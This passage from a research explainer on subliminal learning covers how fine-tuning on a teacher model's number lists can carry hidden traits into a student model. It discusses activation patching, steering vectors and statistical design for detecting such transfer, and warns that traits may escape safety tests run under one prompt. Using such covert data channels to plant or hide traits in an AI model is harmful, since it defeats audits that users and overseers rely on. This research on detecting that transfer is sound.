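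The copied values reflect both the Qwen prompt and the training, and prompts alone may change how often the model names an animal. An additional control, patching from an untrained model with the Qwen prompt, would show how much of the change comes from the prompt.

### Why the effect is called fragile

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning fragile because small changes to the context can remove it or greatly change its strength. (The choice of LoRA rank can do this too.) Replacing the system prompt between training and testing usually removed it, and Egan and colleagues note that Schrodi and colleagues reported the same. Even when training and testing shared a prompt, the outcome depended heavily on which one it was. These are the percentages at rank 8:

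| Prompt in training and testing | Cat | Eagle | Owl | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces the model as Qwen | 39.0 | 22.8 | 10.9 | 20.8 |
| Introduces the model as Claude | 0.7 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 65.6 |
| Three sentences of nonsense | 1.3 | 39.6 | 16.8 | 10.2 |
| "You are helpful." | 0.9 | 11.3 | 2.5 | 12.8 |

A shared prompt is clearly not enough, since cats did well only with Qwen's prompt. Nief and colleagues suggest that the effect tends to be weak when the prompt doesn't name a model that the training can attach to. That fits the results for cats and wolves, but eagles and owls scored highest with the nonsense prompt. The length of the shared text may also matter, because the nonsense prompt is much longer than "You are helpful." and Hu and colleagues got stronger transmission by adding meaningless tokens. Without the untrained model's rates under these prompts, it is hard to know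 which differences come from training.

The trait can also appear when the prompt doesn't exactly match the training prompt. Owl students trained with the Qwen text in the system prompt scored 46.0% at rank 8 when that text was moved to the start of the user's message, and 10.9% when it stayed in the system prompt. Moving the text may itself raise owl scores, since even the rank-1 student scored 33.7% with the text moved and 0.6% with it in the system prompt.

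The preference can fairly be called fragile because it appears only in certain contexts, but it can still be a real trait. The patching results suggest that the signal works in many places once the model has produced it. This dependence on context calls for caution in safety testing, because a student model could pass every test under an empty prompt and still show the trait to users whose software supplies the default prompt.

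## What measurements inside the model can establish

Most of the tests so far score a model by its answers. Researchers can also examine the vectors inside it, and Velmurugan distinguishes four things a "link" between 087 and the owl could mean there. The probabilities of the two tokens may rise and fall together. Their output vectors, the fixed vectors that turn internal states into logits, may point in similar directions. A researcher may be able to read the coming answer from the model's internal state before the last layer. Or that state may control the answer, so that replacing it changes what the model writes next. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others.

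These are the results for frozen Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using 18 animals and the prompts about loving a number:

| Measurement | 8B | 70B | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and number probabilities vary together | 0.109 | 0.085 | −0.024 (−0.056 to +0.009) |
| Similar output vectors predict a number's effect | 0.188 | 0.108 | −0.080 (−0.127 to −0.035) |
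| The answer is readable from a hidden state | 0.259 | 0.269 | +0.010 (−0.028 to +0.045) |
| The hidden state controls the answer | 0.254 | 0.540 | +0.286 (+0.272 to +0.300) |

The top two rows are correlations and the bottom two are averages across the network's layers, so comparisons between rows mean little. An interval that includes zero leaves the direction of the change unknown, but it does not show that nothing changed.

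### Output-vector geometry

In its last step, the model takes the dot product of its final internal state with each token's output vector, and the result is that token's logit. If the vectors for "owl" and 087 point in similar directions, a state that gives one of them a high logit tends to give the other a high logit too. This is the simplest version of token entanglement. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

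$$g(a,n) = \cos(u_a, u_n) = \frac{u_a \cdot u_n}{\lVert u_a\rVert\,\lVert u_n\rVert}$$

For each animal, Velmurugan correlated $g(a,n)$ with the animal's log-probability after the prompt about number $n$, across all 1,110 short numbers. The average correlation was 0.188 in the smaller model and 0.108 in the larger one, and 14 of the 18 animals had a lower correlation in the larger model. These averages correspond to about 3.5% and 1.2% of the variance between numbers, respectively.

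Some of this may still be unrelated to the particular animal. To check, Velmurugan tried to predict each animal's response from the *other* 17 animals' output vectors and subtracted the average result. That left 0.155 in the 8B model and 0.046 in the 70B model, so more than half of the larger model's 0.108 would have appeared with the wrong animal's vector. In that model, the geometry mostly predicts which numbers favour animals in general, and only weakly predicts which number belongs to which animal.

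The geometry of a model's output vectors can still cause transfer when an experimenter builds the training around it. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which the trait was a favourite digit. Of the 40 tokens with output vectors closest to that digit's, 36 were other number tokens. Before the student trained, the geometry predicted how much of the trait would leak, and replacing the output vectors with ones whose similarity was set by hand changed the leakage. In another test, no teacher had the trait. Raising the probability of the digit's neighbours in the training targets was enough to install it, even though the loss left out the digit itself. But the trait here is a number and so are most of its neighbours, and the output vectors for "owl" and "087" may not be nearly close enough for the same thing to happen.

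### Reading the answer early

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 32 in the smaller Llama and 80 in the larger. For each token it keeps a running vector, the hidden state, and each layer adds something to it. The model applies its output vectors only to the final hidden state, but a researcher can apply them earlier:

$$q_{\ell,p}(a) = u_a^{\top} N(h_{\ell,p})$$

Here $h_{\ell,p}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$, and $N$ is the rescaling the model normally does just before its last step. If $q(\text{owl})$ at layer 20 is already higher for the numbers that will end up favouring the owl, the answer is partly readable at that layer.

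Velmurugan computed this agreement at every layer and averaged it over depth to get the 0.259 and 0.269 in the table. At the position just before the answer, the agreement reached half its final value about 72% of the way through the smaller model and 74% through the larger. At the position of the number itself, it stayed very low throughout (averages of 0.051 and 0.036). So applying the model's own output layer to the hidden state at 087 gives little sign of "owl". The hidden state might still carry the same information in a form this method can't detect, because the method trains no classifier to look for it.

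Later layers may ignore information that a researcher can read from the model's internal state, so the researcher has to change that state to find out whether it affects the output.

### Swapping states between two prompts

Velmurugan did this with activation patching between pairs of number prompts. The model processes a donor prompt, such as "You love 087", and the researcher saves the hidden state at the last position before the answer. The model then processes a recipient prompt about another number, and the researcher replaces its hidden state at the same position and layer with the saved one. The later layers run as usual and can still use the recipient's number, because the rest of the prompt is unchanged.

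Write $z_a(n)$ for the logit of animal $a$ after number $n$, minus the average logit of the other animals. For each animal and depth, Velmurugan fitted

$$z_a(\text{patched}) = \alpha + \beta_{\text{donor}}\, z_a(d) + \gamma_{\text{recipient}}\, z_a(r) + \varepsilon$$

where $d$ is the donor number and $r$ the recipient number. If the answer follows the donor completely, $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0. The intercept $\alpha$ absorbs the animal's usual level, and subtracting the other animals removes any rise that they all share. The regression therefore works on something close to the pairing term, and a general salience effect can't easily produce a high $\beta$.

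Here is what the coefficients mean halfway through the network, with invented scores. Suppose that the owl's score is 1.0 after 087 and 0.2 after 512, that 087 is the donor, and that $\alpha$ is zero. In the 8B model, the coefficients were 0.038 and 0.943, so the patched score would be

$$0.038 \times 1.0 + 0.943 \times 0.2 \approx 0.23$$

and the swap would hardly matter. In the 70B model they were 0.773 and 0.189, so the patched score would be 0.81, most of the way to the donor's 1.0. Averaged over depth, donor control rose from 0.254 to 0.540, and it rose for every animal.

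Close to the last layer, $\beta$ has to approach 1 in any model, because the model computes its answer from this one state, so the useful comparison is how early it does. Velmurugan measured only five depths and drew straight lines between them, so the averages are rough. But if donor control never falls as depth increases, the measurements imply an average of at most 0.35 for the smaller model and at least 0.42 for the larger, so the coarse spacing can't explain the difference. "Early" is relative to each model's total depth, since half of the larger model's 80 layers is already more than the smaller model has. With eight layers left, donor control was 0.592 in the 8B model and 0.948 in the 70B model.

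Three checks support the reading that the copied state carries information about a particular number and animal:

- **Wrong concept.** Velmurugan tried to predict the owl's patched score from the donor's score for a different animal, using all 17 possible reassignments. The highest average over depth was about 0.01 in each model, so the patch doesn't just push all animals around together.
- **Permuted donor.** Here the predictor is the score of a number that was not the donor. The coefficients stayed near zero.
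- **Identity.** Copying a state back into the run it came from should change nothing, and the error was exactly zero. This only tests the software.

The permuted-donor check revealed a mistake in Velmurugan's first method, which used subtraction with the recipient's score on both sides. The same coupling affects regressions of a change on its baseline. For example, suppose an experimenter regresses the patched score minus the recipient's score on the donor's score minus the recipient's score. If the patched score doesn't depend on the recipient's, replacing the donor's score with a random number would still give a slope of about 0.5. Velmurugan replaced the method before collecting the main data and disclosed the change.

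A high $\beta$ shows where in the network a number's influence has reached the answer position. Because $\beta$ is a slope, it doesn't measure the size of that influence, and it could be 0.95 even if every number had a trivial effect on the owl answer. It also doesn't identify the feature that carries the influence, and Velmurugan doesn't claim that it does.

### Following a trait from teacher to student

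These measurements all concern frozen models. Blank and colleagues used hidden states to follow a trait through training. With $x$ for a request for numbers, $h_0$ for the original model's hidden state and $h_S$ for the student's, they computed two average shifts:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_0(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_S(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

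The teacher vector comes from comparing one model under two system prompts, and the student vector from comparing two models under the same prompt. If training on the numbers has the same internal effect as telling the model that it loves cats, the two vectors should point in the same direction. Blank and colleagues measured the cosine between them during the first 1,000 training steps. It rose steadily for students whose teachers had the trait but stayed at about 0.1 for a control student.

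Even a cosine of 0.1 is about six times the typical value for two random directions in a model of this size. The comparison still needs the control student, because hidden states have shared directions that random vectors lack, and training on any number lists may move a student slightly along them. Blank and colleagues expected the teacher vectors for different traits to overlap for a similar reason, so they also subtracted the average over traits from each set of vectors. Vectors from matching teachers and students were still similar afterwards, while the similarities for mismatched pairs were mostly near zero.

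However, an aligned vector doesn't establish that the student has acquired a trait. Blank and colleagues also had teachers write numbers while steered with random vectors, which have no recognisable meaning. Students learned those vectors too, with cosines above 0.5 within 1,000 steps. The same happened with vectors meant to produce baby talk and Gen-Z slang, which only weakly affected the teacher's own behaviour. Alignment shows that the student copied something from its teacher, but finding out whether it now prefers cats still requires the behavioural test, with a control student.

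### Adding and removing the vector

To test whether the vector causes the preference, Blank and colleagues first added $v_{\text{student}}$ to the hidden states of the untrained model. It named the target animal significantly more often, with no training and no cat prompt. They then removed the vector from the trained student. Setting the component along this direction to zero could disturb the model in unrelated ways, so they restored it to the value it has in the original model:

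$$h_S \leftarrow h_S - \hat v\,\hat v^{\top}(h_S - h_0)$$

Here $\hat v$ is $v_{\text{student}}$ scaled to length one. The intervention undoes only the part of the training change that lies along $\hat v$. It removed over half of the trait-related answers.

They ran similar tests on the teacher, which take more compute because each requires training a new student. When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from a prompted teacher while it wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they dropped the prompt and steered the teacher with the vector instead, students acquired the trait.

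Removing more than half of the effect can still leave a large one. In another experiment by Blank and colleagues, Qwen students named cats in 67.7% of answers on average, against 2.0% for the untrained model, and halving such a rate would leave about 34%. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that for Qwen, removing the vector doesn't eliminate the cat preference and adding it doesn't fully reproduce it. The results were also less clear after ten passes through the data than after two. One possible reason is that $v_{\text{student}}$ is an average over many prompts, so it misses whatever changes from prompt to prompt. With other LoRA settings, removing the vector eliminated nearly all of the effect, so the unexplained share depends on the training setup.

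The teacher's prompt also changes the numbers more than the vector does. Blank and colleagues measured how well the untrained model predicts a cat-loving teacher's lists. Its average loss per token was 0.727 with no prompt, 0.682 with the vector added at the marker that opens the reply, and about 0.586 with the cat prompt. The vector closed 32% of the gap between no prompt and the cat prompt. Most of the remaining 68% may be irrelevant to the student's preference, since students of teachers without the vector acquired so little of that preference.

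The experimenters tuned the layer and strength for each test, and their choices differed a lot. In Qwen, for example, they added the student vector at every layer with a strength of 0.6, but the teacher vector only at layer 23 with a strength of 3. With this much freedom to tune, a vector for the wrong animal might also have an effect, so a fair comparison requires a wrong-animal vector tuned just as carefully.

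### Students that don't seem to copy the vector

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports an apparently conflicting result in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Students of teachers that had been steered towards cats copied the steering vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the experimenters had applied it. Students of prompted teachers showed no peak at any layer, although they acquired the preference for cats at least as well.

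The two groups compared their students with different vectors. Blank and colleagues' vector is the shift caused by a prompt about loving cats. The other study's vector comes from asking the model "Tell me about cats" and subtracting the average over 55 animals, so it represents cats as a topic. A prompted student could easily move along the first vector but not the second. The groups also measured the student's shift at different token positions.

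That doesn't settle the dispute, because the second study failed to train a single steering vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers. Morgulis and Hewitt also failed with prompted teachers. With steered teachers, they recovered a vector with a high cosine to the original, while numbers from an unsteered model gave a cosine near zero. Their students' hidden states also shifted mainly at the layers where the teacher had been steered, and generally moved the opposite way when they subtracted the vector instead of adding it. These results are very good evidence that students of steered teachers copy the vector.

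Failing to recover a vector from a set of numbers doesn't prove that the numbers lack it. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, steered a teacher with a known vector $\Delta_T$ and trained a student vector $\Delta_S$ on its lists. Near the start of training, the push on the student's vector is approximately

$$F(\Delta_T - \Delta_S) - \bar\xi_N$$

The Fisher matrix $F$ describes how strongly each direction affects the model's predictions about numbers. The first training step barely moves the student along directions that hardly affect these predictions, so it points along $F\Delta_T$, which can be far from $\Delta_T$. Longer training gradually corrects this but also magnifies $\bar\xi_N$, the noise that arises because the student sees one sampled token at each position instead of the teacher's full probabilities.

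When Chen and colleagues gave the student the full probabilities, a few hundred lists were enough to recover the vector almost exactly. With sampled tokens, even tens of thousands of lists were not nearly enough. A fit to sampled numbers can therefore miss a direction that is present in the data. This result makes the failures with prompted teachers less informative, but it doesn't explain them, because Chen and colleagues tested neither prompted teachers nor students trained with LoRA.

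### Predicting which traits will transfer

If the student mostly learns the teacher's vector, it should be possible to predict transmission without training anything. Blank and colleagues steered the untrained Qwen model with the teacher vector for each of 16 animals and recorded the highest rate at which it named the animal. They also trained students on numbers from teachers prompted to love those animals. The correlation between the steering rate and the transmission rate was 0.752. Raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had a steering rate of zero, and students didn't acquire a preference for any of them. The peacock was an exception. It had a high steering rate but no transmission after two passes through the data, though after ten passes its transmission rate was close to its steering rate.

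Steering can also make an animal salient without making it preferred. Blank and colleagues noticed that a model steered too strongly names the animal whatever the question, including "What's your least favorite animal?" For Llama and OLMo, they therefore counted only steering strengths that kept the animal below 10% on such negative questions. The same check is useful for number prompts. If 087 makes the model name the owl as both its favourite and its least favourite animal, the number has made the word "owl" more likely without making the model prefer owls.

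Velmurugan's check on 16 animals, mentioned earlier, gave these correlations with published student results. The last column gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated here as if the animals were independent:

| Measured before training | Correlation with transmission | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of steering | 0.768 | 0.44 to 0.92 |
| Output-vector geometry | 0.562 | 0.09 to 0.83 |
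| Donor control | 0.111 | −0.41 to 0.58 |

The geometry result was not significant after correction for testing several measures (adjusted p-value of 0.078). The intervals for steering and geometry, based on 16 animals, overlap so much that they give little indication of which predicts better. The steering benchmark comes from Blank and colleagues' released data, so the 0.768 should not count as independent confirmation of their 0.752.

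The low figure for donor control isn't surprising. Donor control measures how *early* the answer position takes over a number's influence, and there is no obvious reason why an animal whose answer settles early should be easier to transmit. Neither donor control nor geometry measures how much a number changes an animal's probability, so it remains untested whether the size of the 087 effect predicts which traits students acquire.

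### Why a trait prompt differs from a number cue

Steering strength is also a prompt-time measurement, because the teacher vector comes from a prompt in a frozen model. Blank and colleagues' results therefore make the distinction between prompting and training less clear. A prompt about loving cats shifts the teacher's hidden states in some direction, and training a student on the numbers the prompted teacher generates shifts the student's hidden states in a similar direction, even without the prompt. To some extent, the student behaves as if it had been given the teacher's prompt.

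Hu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the data. They show that, on average and under mild assumptions, no other system prompt predicts a teacher's numbers as well as the one the teacher had. So in principle, a list of numbers from a cat-loving teacher identifies the sentence "You love cats". Their search for such prompts optimises a prompt made of free vectors, has the model put it into words, and keeps the wordings that best predict the numbers. The recovered prompt named the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

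The search also succeeded on some datasets that did not give students the preference. Recovering "loves cats" from the numbers therefore shows that the teacher's trait left a signal in them, but not that a student trained on them loves cats.

The trait prompt "You love owls" names the animal, so it predictably produces an internal direction for loving owls. The number cue "You love 087" doesn't name it, and could make "owl" more likely in another way, such as by making the model's favourites less fixed in general. To compare the two, an experimenter could measure the average shift in hidden states after 087, subtract the average over other numbers, and take the cosine of the result with the owl teacher's vector. A high cosine would suggest that the cue activates the same internal preference as the trait prompt, but it wouldn't show that students acquire the preference through 087.

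That route doesn't seem to be necessary, because Schrodi and colleagues, as described earlier, report that transmission survives without the entangled tokens. Blank and colleagues add that a student of a cat-loving teacher never names the cat as its least favourite animal. If training had only made the token "cat" more probable, the student should have named the cat more often as both its favourite and its least favourite animal.

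An experiment with noise suggests that ordinary meanings don't carry the signal either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* describes adding random noise to the original model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If numbers carried the trait through learned associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives, the noise should have weakened transmission. But the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. The study measured these changes against the noisy model before training, however, and noise might make a model's preferences easier for any fine-tuning to disturb. Testing for that would require a noisy control student.

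### Traces on unrelated text

Training can leave detectable changes in a model's hidden states even when the input is unrelated to the trait. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of ordinary web text. They averaged the difference in hidden states at each position, then translated it into words or added it back to the model to see what text the model would generate.

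One of the 33 was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number lists. The words closest to its average difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference back and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply shifted to cat coffee. Another language model, given only these results, correctly identified the preference for cats that the training had produced.

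Salience can't explain such a trace, because both models process the same web text and it contains no cue, so the trace must come from training. Attributing it to the teacher's preference for cats would still require comparing it with a control student's trace. Neutral number lists seem unlikely to produce "kitty", but this result comes from a single model.

A missing trace is harder to interpret, because a model can keep most of what it learned after the trace has faded. Minder and colleagues trained other models on documents containing false facts and found that adding one ordinary web text for every ten training documents greatly weakened the trace. The false beliefs also weakened in one small Llama model, but they weakened much less in the Qwen and Gemma models.

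## A design that separates the explanations

Studies of prompting and of training usually differ in their models, animals and questions, which makes their results hard to compare. A single experiment can cover both if three models answer the same questions after each of three prompts. The models are the untrained model, a control student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, and a trait student trained on an owl-loving teacher's numbers. The prompts contain no cue, an unrelated number, or the number matched to the owl. Here are invented rates of answering "owl":

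| | No cue | Unrelated number | Matched number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| Control student | 6% | 10% | 21% |
| Trait student | 25% | 30% | 41% |

### Reading the nine rates

In the untrained model, an unrelated number raises the rate from 5% to 9%, a general cue effect of 4 points. The matched number raises it to 20%, 11 points more than the unrelated number does. Those 11 points are evidence for a specific association, provided the matched number doesn't raise the rates for other animals by as much.

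Transmission is the difference between the two students' scores with no cue, 25 − 6 = 19 points. The trait student also scores 20 points above the untrained model, so it meets both parts of the definition. The remaining point of that 20-point gap comes from fine-tuning on number lists in general.

The matched number adds 16 points in the trait student and 15 in the control student, so training barely changed the response to it. The one-point difference is not specific to the matched number, because the matched number adds 11 points more than the unrelated numbers in all three models.

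An experimenter who tested only the trait student with the matched number and compared it with the untrained model with no cue would find a rise of 36 points. The full table shows that 1 point of this rise comes from fine-tuning, 19 from transmission, 15 from the cue and 1 from the changed response to the cue.

The conclusion about the changed response depends on the scale. In log-odds, the matched number adds 1.43 in the control student but only 0.73 in the trait student. If the effects of the trait and the cue were additive in log-odds, the trait student would have reached 58% with the matched number instead of 41%. The experimenter therefore has to choose the scale before seeing the results.

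### What to fix in advance

Twelve animals would be a reasonable number. At least one should be an animal that other groups have transmitted in the same model with the same settings, because a failure with that animal would point to a problem in the training. The animals should be chosen based on the untrained model's baseline. Nief and colleagues found that Qwen strongly prefers pandas under its default system prompt, which makes the panda results hard to interpret. It is fine to drop such an animal beforehand, but not after seeing the students' answers. Velmurugan fixed a list of 18 animals and removed none.

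**Numbers.** The experimenter picks each animal's matched number using the untrained model and a separate set of questions, then uses that number for all three models. Picking the best number again for each student would favor numbers that scored well on that student by chance. The unrelated numbers are the other three-digit numbers, including those matched to other animals.

**Templates.** The cue should follow the system prompt used in training, not replace it. In Qwen, a custom system message removes the default text that introduces the model as Qwen, and the trait may depend on that text. If it does, a system message that mentions a number could lower the trait student's rate from 25% to 8% by removing the default text, and the number would appear to have suppressed the trait.

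The **scoring rule** covers the scale, the spellings that count as an answer, and how to treat replies that don't answer the question. It should also specify what each set of questions is used for. Tang and colleagues used one set of 50 prompts to train teachers, another to select them and a third to score students. They also gave every teacher, including the neutral one, the same 100,000 requests for numbers, so the requests couldn't favour one group.

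**Exclusions.** In their experiments with soft labels, Tang and colleagues excluded any student whose perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was more than five times the untrained model's. They measured perplexity on ordinary text, without regard to the animal, so the rule can't select for the desired result. It can still exclude every student in a group, as it did in one setting. The plan should specify that such a setting counts as no result, and that a trait student is never excluded for failing to acquire the trait.

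Velmurugan also listed the result that would weaken the intended interpretation of each question. For example, the claim of a specific association would weaken if the owl's number raised the probability of "eagle" as much as that of "owl".

### What each pattern supports

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| In the untrained model, matched and unrelated numbers raise the answer equally | A salience effect |
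| In the untrained model, the matched number raises its own animal more than unrelated numbers do, and doesn't do this for other animals | A specific association that existed before the experiment |
| With no cue, both students exceed the untrained model equally | An effect of fine-tuning on number lists |
| With no cue, the trait student exceeds the control student and the untrained model | Transmission |
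| With no cue, the trait student exceeds the control student but not the untrained model | The teacher's trait made a difference, but the student has no stronger preference than before |
| The trait student exceeds the control student after any number, but not with no cue | A trait that depends on the context |
| The trait student exceeds the control student only after the matched number | Training created or strengthened a response to that number |
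| The students agree under every prompt, and no animal in the experiment transferred | None, because the training settings may be unable to transmit any trait |
| All nine rates are close to 0%, or all are close to 100% | None, because the measure has no room to show a difference |
| The trait student exceeds the control student, with one dataset for each | None, because the two datasets may differ by chance |

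The worked example fits both the row for a specific association and the row for transmission. It therefore shows that the owl has a matched number and that the student acquired a preference for owls, but not that the number transmitted the preference. The same nine rates could occur even if the teacher's lists never contained the matched number. Only changing the training data, for example with the deletion test described earlier, can show whether the number matters in training.

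The experiment should also measure each student's probability for each of the twelve animals, which requires no further training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) arranges such results in a trait-transfer matrix, with the teacher's trait on one axis and the student's possible answers on the other. According to the paper, testing only the teacher's own trait can miss effects on other traits.

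### Answers are not students

Suppose each student answers 50 questions 100 times. If its 5,000 answers were independent, a rate of 25% would have a standard error of only 0.6 points. But they all come from the same set of weights, so if the student's dataset happened to favour owls, that accident would affect all 5,000 answers.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes the general mistake as pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they were separate units. The survey statistician Kish's design effect shows how much it matters:

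$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$$

Here $\bar n$ is the number of answers per student and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers from the same student. At a rate of 25%, even a small $\rho$ of 0.05 means that the students' rates have a standard deviation of 9.7 points. With 5,000 answers per student, the design effect is 251, so one student's answers are worth about 20 independent ones. With six students, the standard error is 4.0 points, while treating all 30,000 answers as independent gives 0.25 points.

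Clustered standard errors are a common correction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that they adjust for how correlated the answers within a cluster (here, a student) are. If the answers are unrelated, the usual formula holds, and if they are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as a single observation. However, the correction is unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 and gives false positive rates of 8% to 12% for a nominal 5% test with 11 to 20 clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that confidence intervals based on clustered errors fail in small samples, and favours a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

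Few researchers will train 50 students per animal. A simpler method is to give each student one score per prompt and use a permutation test. With seven trait students and seven controls, the experimenter pools the 14 scores for a prompt and calculates the difference between the group averages for every way of labelling seven of them "trait". The p-value is the share of the 3,432 labellings that give a difference at least as large as the one under the true labels.

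### A new dataset for every student

The students in each group should differ in their data, not just in their training seeds, because Nief and colleagues found that the dataset seed explained most of the variation. With $D$ datasets and $K$ students per dataset, the variance of a group's average is

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{DK}$$

where $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_T$ are again the standard deviations between datasets and between training runs. Take the earlier figures of 10 and 3 points, and a budget of 12 students. Training each on its own dataset gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Training two on each of six datasets gives 4.2, and training all 12 on one dataset gives 10.0. A second student on the same data is therefore nearly wasted, unless the aim is to estimate $\sigma_T$.

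Making a new dataset means sampling new completions from the teacher. If the teacher acquired its preference through fine-tuning, the experimenter should also train several teachers, since one teacher may transmit the preference unusually well.

Twelve animals with seven datasets each, plus seven neutral datasets, require 91 students. Nief and colleagues needed just under an hour on one GPU to generate a dataset, train a student and evaluate it, so the whole experiment would take less than four days on one GPU. (Testing with extra prompts would add some time.)

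### Resampling animals and numbers

The averages also depend on which animals and numbers happened to be chosen. Twelve animals and 100 numbers give 1,200 scores, but the scores aren't independent. If "cat" rises after every number, those 100 high scores have one cause. Likewise, a number that disturbs every answer affects twelve scores at once.

Velmurugan handled this in the patching experiment with a crossed bootstrap. Each of 20,000 repetitions drew 18 animals from the list of 18 and 128 number pairs from the 128 tested, both with replacement. If an animal was drawn twice, all its scores counted twice. The two directions of each pair stayed together, as did the results from the two models under comparison. The interval is the middle 95% of the recalculated results. Velmurugan also left out each pair in turn, and the main result stayed between 0.285 and 0.288, so no single pair was responsible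 for it.

For the specific association, the experimenter can resample animals together with their matched numbers, and resample the unrelated numbers separately. Transmission needs nested resampling. Tang and colleagues resampled teachers and then the students of each teacher drawn, and here the experimenter would resample animals and then the datasets for each animal. All the animals share the same control students, so each repetition should draw the controls once and use them for every animal. Otherwise, the interval calculation would count one odd control dataset as twelve independent chance deviations.

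Velmurugan notes that the intervals describe the tested animals and number pairs, not other models. Supporting a wider claim requires testing more model families, not just resampling the same data.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Each animal has four tests: the general cue effect, the specific association, transmission and the changed response to the cue. Twelve animals therefore require 48 tests. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^{48} \approx 91\%$.

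Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/48, the next with 0.05/47 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the results it accepts, so it suits an exploratory search of the 132 off-diagonal entries in the trait-transfer matrix. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies these corrections to every comparison it runs, including any the user leaves out of the report.

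The correction affects how much data the experiment needs. Holm's first threshold is 0.00104. With six students in each group, the smallest two-sided p-value the permutation test can give is 2/924, or 0.0022, so no animal could pass however large its effect. With seven, the smallest is 2/3,432, or 0.0006, which is low enough to pass. For the specific association, ranking the matched number against 99 random ones gives a p-value of at least 0.01, which is too high. Ranking it among all 1,000 three-digit numbers lowers the minimum to 0.001, which just passes.

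The alternative is to name one main test in advance, such as average transmission over the twelve animals, and call the rest exploratory. That usually makes more sense than trying to establish an effect for a single animal, such as owls, with only seven student models.

### Testing the analysis before collecting data

The analysis should first run on data that contain no effect. Velmurugan's first method for analysing swapped hidden states, which failed the permuted-donor check, shows why. Write $D$ and $R$ for the animal's ordinary scores after the donor and recipient numbers, and suppose the score after the swap is

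$$P = \beta D + (1-\beta)R$$

A simple subtraction method regresses $P - R$ on $D - R$. Since $P - R = \beta(D-R)$, the slope is exactly $\beta$, and the regression shows no sign of a problem.

Now replace $D$ in the predictor with $D'$, the score of a number that had no part in the swap. The slope should be zero. If all the scores are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, it is instead

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\beta(D-R),\ D'-R)}{\operatorname{Var}(D'-R)} = \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\beta}{2}$$

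The irrelevant number $D'$ gets a coefficient of one half because $R$ appears on both sides of the regression. Only the permutation test shows this. Regressing $P$ on the donor's score and $R$ as separate predictors gives $D'$ a coefficient of zero.

Velmurugan found the error while validating the method on the smaller model, kept the invalid method in the analysis record, and doesn't call the study an unchanged preregistration. If Velmurugan had found the error after the main results, readers would have had to wonder whether those results influenced the choice of a new method.

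The nine-cell design has the same trap. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether animals with large number effects also transmit well. For each animal, they might correlate

$$U_{\text{matched}} - U_{\text{none}} \quad \text{with} \quad T_{\text{none}} - U_{\text{none}}$$

where $U$ is the untrained model's score and $T$ the trait student's. Both differences contain $U_{\text{none}}$. If the scores were independent noise of equal variance, the expected correlation would be 0.5, which with 16 animals is about enough for significance at the 5% level. Using $U_{\text{matched}} - U_{\text{unrelated}}$ and $T_{\text{none}} - C_{\text{none}}$, with $C$ for the control student, avoids the shared term.

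The experimenter can run two null tests before training any students. The first pairs each animal with another animal's matched number, which should make the specific association disappear. The second simulates trait and control students with the same true average but realistic differences between datasets. In 1,000 simulations, a sound analysis should falsely detect transmission about 50 times. With the figures above ($\rho = 0.05$ and 5,000 answers per student), an analysis that treats the answers as independent would do so about 900 times.

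### Without fine-tuning

A researcher who can't fine-tune a model can still run the conditions in the top row of the table. The three rates in that row (5%, 9% and 20%) are enough to estimate the general cue effect and the specific association, using the same fixed choices, resampling and null tests. If the model's output probabilities are available, testing all 1,000 three-digit numbers takes little compute.

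If the model gives only sampled answers, detecting a rise from 5% to 9% with 80% power takes about 630 answers per prompt. For the unrelated numbers, the researcher should collect one answer after each of 630 different numbers, because 630 answers after the same number would mostly measure that number's effect.

The top row can't show whether an owl-loving teacher's lists would change a student, whether the matched number would carry the preference if they did, or whether training would change the response to the cue. A null result has the same limits, because a model that doesn't respond to 087 might still acquire the preference for owls from a teacher's lists.

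Comparing the prompt effects with published transmission rates can suggest which animals to study next, but it can't replace the missing rows, particularly when each published rate comes from a single training run. If another group has released its trained students, however, the researcher can test those with all three prompts. The release would need to include matched controls and students trained on several datasets.
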